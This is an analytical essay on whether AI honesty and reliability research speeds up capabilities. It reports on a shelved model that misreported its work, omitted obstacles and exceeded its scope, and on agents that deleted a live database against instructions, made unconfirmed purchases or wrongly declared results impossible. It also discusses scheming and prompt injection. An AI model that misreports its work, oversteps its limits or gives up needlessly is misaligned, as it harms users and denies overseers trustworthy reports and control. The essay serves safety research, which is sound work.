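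Yet Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and stopping it from being lazy. In this one case, a model got better at finishing its work even as it got worse at describing that work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that honesty is the same thing as capability.

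The work on persistence made the model more useful and, other things being equal, easier to sell. It didn't slow anything down. The release stopped because OpenAI had a standard for honest reporting and authorised behaviour, and tests that showed the model didn't meet it. Research on detecting dishonesty helped make that possible.

Honesty training could have brought the release of GPT-6.1 Astra forward. OpenAI could have launched the model in October if it had known how to make it more persistent without making it more deceptive or more willing to overstep. If a company holds its models to a fixed standard, better tests delay releases, while better training speeds them up. A company with no standard releases on time regardless of tests or training, so honesty training only makes its product less deceptive.

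It is also unclear how much OpenAI's decision slowed AI down. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra might have come out then anyway. OpenAI said it hoped to build future models on the same base model, so it didn't throw that work away. A company can also use a model internally before releasing it, so a later release wouldn't necessarily slow its own research.

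OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, "slow the pace of model releases", but it doesn't estimate the delay. In August it had also slowed the scaling of its models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But rivals may not wait, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. If customers switch to another company, a strict standard delays one firm's products more than it delays the field.

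The standard did not rule out every decline in honesty, either. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and OpenAI released them. Perhaps the decline was smaller than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra was unacceptable because it overstepped its scope.

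The two releases also give mixed evidence on whether companies would fix overselling anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, even a company that cared only about its customers might have held it back. But OpenAI then sold models that were less open about obstacles than their predecessor, so customers' wishes evidently don't guarantee steady progress.

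### Accidents with agents already in use

Byrnes and Bushnaq judge reliability work mainly by its effect on when dangerous AI arrives and how well people prepare for it. This leaves out the harm that unreliable systems do in the meantime. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Companies will keep deploying systems like these whatever safety researchers do, and fewer failures would directly help the people who use them.

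Companies also have their strongest incentives to fix reliability, because customers get angry when an AI deletes their database. So outside researchers may only make the fix arrive sooner. But a fix that arrives six months sooner still prevents six months of accidents.

The benefit of more reliable agents could disappear if companies respond by supervising them less. Suppose agents do a million tasks and fail at 1% of them, and human reviewers catch 90% of the 10,000 failures. The other 1,000 reach customers. If the failure rate falls to 0.1% and the company dismisses the reviewers, 1,000 failures still reach customers, and more will if the company also uses the agents for more tasks. Rabanser and colleagues warn that good reliability scores could be used to justify deploying agents too early, and they want requirements to become stricter as agents get more autonomy.

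Honesty makes this outcome less likely because it gives companies an option between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. If the agents flag 80% of their remaining failures and someone deals with those, only 200 failures get through. The company can keep a few reviewers for the flagged work and still save most of the cost of reviewing everything.

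## Which honesty and reliability work favours safety over capability?

Some people think it makes little sense to judge honesty and reliability work as a whole, because an agent that flags its failures affects a company differently from one that fails less often. They would rather compare how much each project helps safety with how much it helps capability.

### Splitting up truthfulness

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside took this approach in 2022, when they looked for areas of safety research that wouldn't make AI more capable in general. For each area, they asked how far general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how far work on the problem would add to general progress.

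They thought honesty did well on both. They saw little evidence that models become honest just by becoming more capable, and suspected that lying might work better for stronger models. They also expected honesty research to add little to capability, as long as researchers didn't confuse it with research on truthfulness, which usually combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Of these, only accuracy is plainly the same as general capability.

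Suppose an engineer asks an AI whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and the AI wrongly says that it certainly can. Perhaps it miscalculated the load, in which case it needs to get better at engineering. Perhaps it was only 70% confident but presented its answer as certain. Or perhaps it worked out that the bridge would collapse but said what the engineer wanted to hear. A developer could fix either of the last two faults without teaching the model any engineering.

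A reader of the post objected that some oversight methods need accuracy as well as honesty. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges who is right. In iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to answer harder questions than they could alone, then train better assistants on the results. Both methods need somebody who can tell whether a claim is true. Honesty isn't enough, since two honest debaters that share a false belief will never challenge it.

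But the people developing these methods don't have to improve accuracy themselves, because capability researchers will keep doing so for their own reasons. The same reader suggested that the developers use the most accurate models available and work on other obstacles, and agreed that honesty research carried less danger of spillover.

The warning that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge, mentioned earlier, is harder to dismiss. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that researchers might avoid this by studying a model's concept of truth instead of querying what it knows, but the distinction is slight. If a tool reliably shows whether a model takes a statement to be true, anyone can use it to find out what the model knows through yes-or-no questions, and 20 answers are enough to pick one possibility out of about a million. The amount of spillover depends on how much useful knowledge companies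 have failed to get out of their models by ordinary means, which people outside those companies probably don't know.

### One score, two kinds of progress

Even when researchers mean to work on calibration, their measurements may reward knowledge. The Brier score is a common measure of how good probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. It splits into three parts:

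Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the model gives and how often statements given that probability are true. Resolution measures how well the model separates statements that are likely to be true from those that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on the share of statements that are true. If half are true, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every model.

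The table compares four models on such a set of statements. Every model except the first uses two probabilities, assigning the higher one to half of the statements and the lower one to the rest.

| Model | Stated probability | Share actually true | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed but overconfident | 90% or 10% | 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
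| Same model, corrected | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Better informed, still overconfident | 100% or 0% | 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The ignorant model is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score. Correcting the overconfident model's numbers improves its score by 0.01 without adding knowledge, while teaching it more improves its score by 0.07 and leaves it exactly as overconfident. A team that reported only the Brier score could therefore present ordinary capability progress as better calibration. This is presumably why *Safetywashing* found that its two measures of calibration correlated so differently with capability.

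Safety researchers who work to reduce calibration error should also work on resolution, the part of calibration that an alignment team needs most. When a model rates its own answers, resolution measures how well its confidence separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Six features of protective work

Some of the disagreement about spillover comes from the word "capability". *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that if capability includes doing what people want, it also includes safety, since people presumably don't want catastrophes. By that definition, an agent that admits to skipping an experiment is more capable than one that doesn't admit it, even though it can't do anything new. People who worry about dangerous AI are more concerned with what a system could do if it tried.

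With that in mind, six features make a project more likely to be differentially protective:

1. It changes what a model reports, not what it knows.
2. It leaves the model's underlying abilities as they are.
3. It helps most on hard-to-check tasks.
4. AI companies wouldn't do it soon anyway.
5. It is useful even in a model that nobody would buy.
6. Researchers measure its effects on both safety and capability.

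#### Reports and underlying abilities

Changing only a model's reports is the safest place to start, because the model gains no knowledge that it or its users could misuse. But better reports can still lead to better work. In the example from the second section, an AI produced 60 sound results out of 100 and flagged 35 as doubtful, of which three were sound. If it redid all 35 and 40% of the new attempts were sound, its total would rise from 60 to 71. Capability researchers would also want this improvement, although they can often find the failures with a test instead.

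Getting more out of an existing model is also different from building a stronger one. Redwood Research says that the chance of scheming, and the damage a scheming model could do, grow mostly with general capability and depend less on how well a developer has trained the model to do a good job. So a strong model that produces poor work is still as dangerous as other strong models, even though it is only as helpful as a weaker one.

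Suppose a safety team needs 60 units of useful work. If it gets only 60% of what a model could do, it needs a model with a capability of 100. If better training raises this to 80%, a capability of 75 is enough. But the team avoids the extra danger of the stronger model only if nobody builds it. If the company builds it anyway, the team gets 80 units of work instead of 60 but faces the same danger as before.

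#### Hard-to-check tasks

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt advises focusing on tasks that are very hard to check, where judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing it. Greenblatt would have safety researchers try to make AI useful for conceptual research instead of fixing coding agents' misbehaviour.

One reason is that current models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, which Greenblatt thinks hurts safety research significantly more than capability research. Another is that people will probably have to hand nearly all safety work to AI systems once those systems are capable enough, and perhaps quickly. The systems would then have to judge whether their successors deserved the same trust. An agent that writes excellent software but bluffs about conceptual questions would be a bad choice for this job.

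Greenblatt isn't very confident about exactly what people should do, and the claim that models barely try comes mainly from experience with two models that are now old. But the advice doesn't depend much on how often today's models bluff. It depends on companies fixing the problems that they and their customers can see before the ones they can't, which seems likely.

#### What companies would do anyway

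Work that companies would soon do anyway has a smaller effect, good or bad. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an older proposal, says that if one researcher doesn't do something, somebody else probably will, likely within six months. Its author had given up ambitious capability projects, partly out of caution, and always saw someone else do them soon afterwards.

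People sometimes use this to excuse safety research that speeds up AI, but it reduces the benefit they can claim as well as the harm. It can reduce one more than the other if timing matters more for one of them. For example, half a year of better alignment research might be very valuable just before a company decides whether to trust a new system with its safety work, and much less valuable afterwards.

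Outsiders can also encourage companies to shift effort from capability research to reducing sloppiness. Greenblatt thinks this is promising and prefers it to doing the work directly, unless the direct work is carefully chosen. Suppose a company has 100 capability researchers, and a person working to reduce sloppiness speeds up AI 30% as much as one of them does. If ten of the researchers switch to reducing sloppiness, the total speed-up falls to the equivalent of 93 capability researchers. If ten outsiders do that work instead, it rises to the equivalent of 103, though the safety benefit could be the same.

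#### Models nobody would buy

A safety method is less likely to speed up deployment if people can benefit from it without selling anything. Hendrycks and Woodside record the criticism that complete honesty could make a model very unpleasant, because it might undermine its users' most fundamental beliefs. Such a model could be a poor product but still a good auditor, as with the truth serum. A company could still use an unsold model to speed up its own capability research, but the method wouldn't bring in revenue or tempt rivals to release something similar.

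#### Measuring both effects

Researchers who like their own projects are poor judges of whether those projects do more good than harm. *Considerations* reports no known thorough attempt to weigh such effects, and raises the concern that safety researchers are relaxed about them because of groupthink and a wish to carry on with their work. It proposes that one to four people spend up to two years on the question and write practical guidelines. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a more modest remedy, an "X-Risk Sheet" that helps researchers analyse how their own paper bears on existential risk.

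Measuring how much an honesty method improves capability takes more data than people might expect. Suppose a model scores about 80% on a benchmark and a team wants to rule out a gain of one percentage point from its method. If the scores before and after come from independent samples of questions, each sample needs about 12,800 questions for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. Using the same questions both times would reduce that number. Detecting a ten-point gain takes only about 128 questions per sample, so a small test can rule out a large spillover into capability but provides little evidence about a small one.

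### Applying the features to five projects

The table applies the six features to five projects. The entries are judgements. The last column is about whether researchers could measure both effects reasonably well, not whether they do, which depends on the study.

| Project | Changes reports, not knowledge | Leaves abilities alone | Helps most on hard-to-check tasks | Companies unlikely to do it soon | Useful without sales | Both effects measurable |
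|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts before answering | No | Yes | No | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Training a model to abstain | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| An honest copy used only for audits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| More reliable software agents | No | Partly | No | No | Slightly | Partly |
| Tests of conceptual research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Barely |

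#### Looking up facts

Retrieval lets a model search documents before it answers, so it relies less on its memory. This can cut factual errors, but it does so by giving the model more information. A model that makes up answers when its memory fails may still do so when its search fails. Customers want accurate answers, and companies already sell chatbots that search the web, so safety researchers have little to add. Retrieval's most protective feature is probably the link to the source, which lets readers check the answer.

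#### Abstaining

Training a model to say "I don't know" teaches it little new knowledge. Companies have mixed incentives to do this training, because customers dislike false answers but ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. It works best where developers already know which questions the model can't answer, so it is harder to apply to original research.

It could also teach a model to give up too easily. Greenblatt reports that agents often describe a difficult result as impossible when it probably isn't. Suppose a test has 70 questions that a model could answer and 30 that it couldn't. Model A declines 25 of the 30 and five of the 70, while Model B declines all 30 and 40 of the 70. Model B looks better if researchers count only the unanswerable questions, but it has declined more than half of the questions it could have answered. Measuring both effects guards against this as well as spillover.

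#### An honest copy for audits

The "truth serum" proposal does well on most of the features if a company keeps the honest copy in-house. The original model stays unchanged, and auditors learn things about it that they couldn't easily discover themselves.

An honest copy may work less well on lies that arise without goading, because the truth-serum experiments depended heavily on contrived situations in which researchers goaded models into lying. Hendrycks and Woodside had already listed this reliance as a criticism of honesty research, along with the fragility of its tools. A company can also use what it learns from an audit to improve its products. If the copy admits that the original skips difficult experiments, the company will presumably train the next version not to. The audit then speeds up capability research a little, but audits would lose much of their purpose if companies didn't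 fix the faults they reveal.

#### Software agents

Making software agents finish more tasks has almost none of the six features. Companies are working hard on it, they can test much of the result automatically, and more reliable agents help them build stronger AI.

Some reliability work favours safety more than this. Hendrycks and Woodside distinguish robustness, which includes coping with attacks and rare events, from accuracy on familiar tasks, and argue that existing trends won't produce it. Their example in 2022 was Tesla, which had not solved robustness despite using petabytes of task-specific data. So a project that stopped agents from obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file would protect more than one that made them write better code, although it would still be easy to sell.

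#### Tests of conceptual research

Greenblatt thinks that people will eventually need tests of how well AI does on open-ended tasks that are very hard to check, and that these tests will be difficult to construct. A test doesn't by itself make a model more capable, but it could show that a system that excels at mathematics still can't be trusted to assess an alignment proposal. That might persuade a company to wait.

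But Greenblatt also wants developers to optimise AI to do well on these tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable and can attract many researchers. A test that rewarded good judgement about alignment might also reward good judgement about which capability experiments to run. Developers could keep some tests private and use them only to decide how far to trust a system, but this wouldn't make the system better at alignment research.

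### When the features conflict

The worst conflict is that following Greenblatt's advice means working on hard-to-check tasks, where it is hardest to know whether the work has succeeded. A team that teaches agents to admit failing a software test can count how often they do so, but a team that tries to improve conceptual research may have to ask experts who disagree with one another, and its method might only make the AI better at pleasing them.

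Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to require every project to show that it reduces risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as competitive pressure and a poor safety culture. Their view is reasonable, but it lets researchers invent vague benefits for whatever they already want to do. A sensible compromise is to measure spillover into capability as precisely as possible, since capability benchmarks already exist, and to accept rougher evidence about safety.

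Another conflict concerns adoption, because companies with no interest in developing a method may also have no interest in using it. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that designers are more likely to include safety features when they are cheaper, and a feature that customers like is cheaper still. An honesty method with some commercial appeal could end up in every major model, while one that improves only safety might never be used outside research. Methods that need wide use may therefore have no effect unless they also improve capabilities a little.

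The first two features conflict in work that gets a model to try harder. Such work uses abilities the model already has, but it changes what the model does as well as what it reports. If agents waste 30% of their effort and a new method cuts this to 20%, they do about 14% more useful work with no change in their underlying abilities. Capability teams would get the same gain, unless the method worked mainly on tasks they rarely need to do.

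The most important factors seem to be whether the work helps on hard-to-check tasks and whether companies would do it anyway. Even a very well-measured method that changes only a model's reports achieves little if a company would have introduced it a month later. A method that noticeably improves conceptual alignment research could be worth pursuing even if it also advances capabilities somewhat.

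### Whether to refuse all spillover

Hendrycks and Woodside think that research areas with many researchers should have minimal capability spillover. An online comment that appears to be by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, disputes this kind of rule. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano discusses how he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. RLHF made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, so it is a good test of the rule.

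The comment argues that refusing all safety work with spillover would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in the adoption of AI. It would prefer 10 units of safety progress with 1 unit of capability progress to 1 unit of safety with none. The right comparison, on this view, is

safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where *X* is the harm done by one unit of acceleration. The larger project is then worth 10 − *X* and the smaller one is worth 1, so the larger one is better if *X* is less than 9. Someone who looked only at the ratio of safety to capability would always choose the smaller project, however little it achieved.

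Christiano also thinks the acceleration is small. In the comment, Christiano estimates that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. If dangerous AI were five years away, a 1% speedup would bring it forward by about 18 days. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes a similar claim from Christiano's defence of RLHF research. In that defence, Christiano also argues that it would have become increasingly inevitable for other people to develop RLHF anyway.

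The Conjecture essay calls this a dangerous argument. It contends that advancing capability does much more harm than it appears to, and that a merely plausible case for doing so isn't good enough. Another critic of Christiano argued that his work on RLHF was roughly neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and that otherwise its spillover made it harmful. The first claim repeats the counterfactual argument, and it seems right unless having RLHF early was especially useful. The second assumes that the safety benefits were small, which Christiano denies.

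ChatGPT is the main piece of evidence. Critics say that safety researchers' work on RLHF made it possible much earlier and so set off a race between companies, and one compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability. Christiano replied that people had been underestimating language models and would soon have noticed their abilities anyway. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT more than the research behind it, noting that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without generating publicity. These estimates are far apart, and nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF.

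The estimate of less than 1% is also less reassuring now than when Christiano made it. It assumes safety researchers are a small group whose by-products add a little to everyone else's work. But AI agents now do much of the research at leading companies, so even a few safety researchers could cause a lot of spillover. For example, a method that cut the agents' wasted effort from 30% to 20% would affect every project the agents work on.

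A defender of the stricter rule accepted that the balance of safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but doubted that researchers could be trusted to weigh it, because they are uncertain, have strong incentives to improve models, and compete with one another. The defender thought a rule of minimal spillover would lead to better decisions than letting everyone estimate *X* for themselves. The worry in *Considerations* about motivated reasoning supports this. But people can also follow a simple rule out of habit, and Christiano complained that he had seen no reasonable calculation showing that spillover deserved so much attention.

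The two sides also disagreed about honesty research. The defender of the rule said that it had caused no capability spillover so far. The reply, in the comment that appears to be Christiano's, was that confident false statements were a major obstacle to many uses of AI, so fixing them would be worth a lot of money. Each claim can be true of different work. Many confident falsehoods are confabulations, which a tool that detects only lies would leave in place. Training a model to abstain would remove some of them, and businesses would pay for that. That kind of honesty work therefore has to be judged by comparing its benefits with its harms, while an in-house lie detector comes closer to satisfying the stricter rule.

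Greenblatt is somewhere in between. He thinks making AI companies more commercially successful is generally bad because it speeds up capability, and he wants safety researchers to avoid work that mainly does this. But he also thinks companies might fail to fix sloppiness in their AI systems even when it costs them money, and that handing safety work to AI would very likely end in catastrophe if nobody ever fixed it. He therefore calls the choice a "messy tradeoff".

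He and Christiano recommend similar work despite their different views on acceleration. In his defence of RLHF, Christiano is particularly enthusiastic about training AI to give more correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge them, and about fixing cases in which a model knows something and doesn't tell people. The first is close to Greenblatt's advice about conceptual research, and the second is honesty in the narrow sense that Hendrycks and Woodside prefer.
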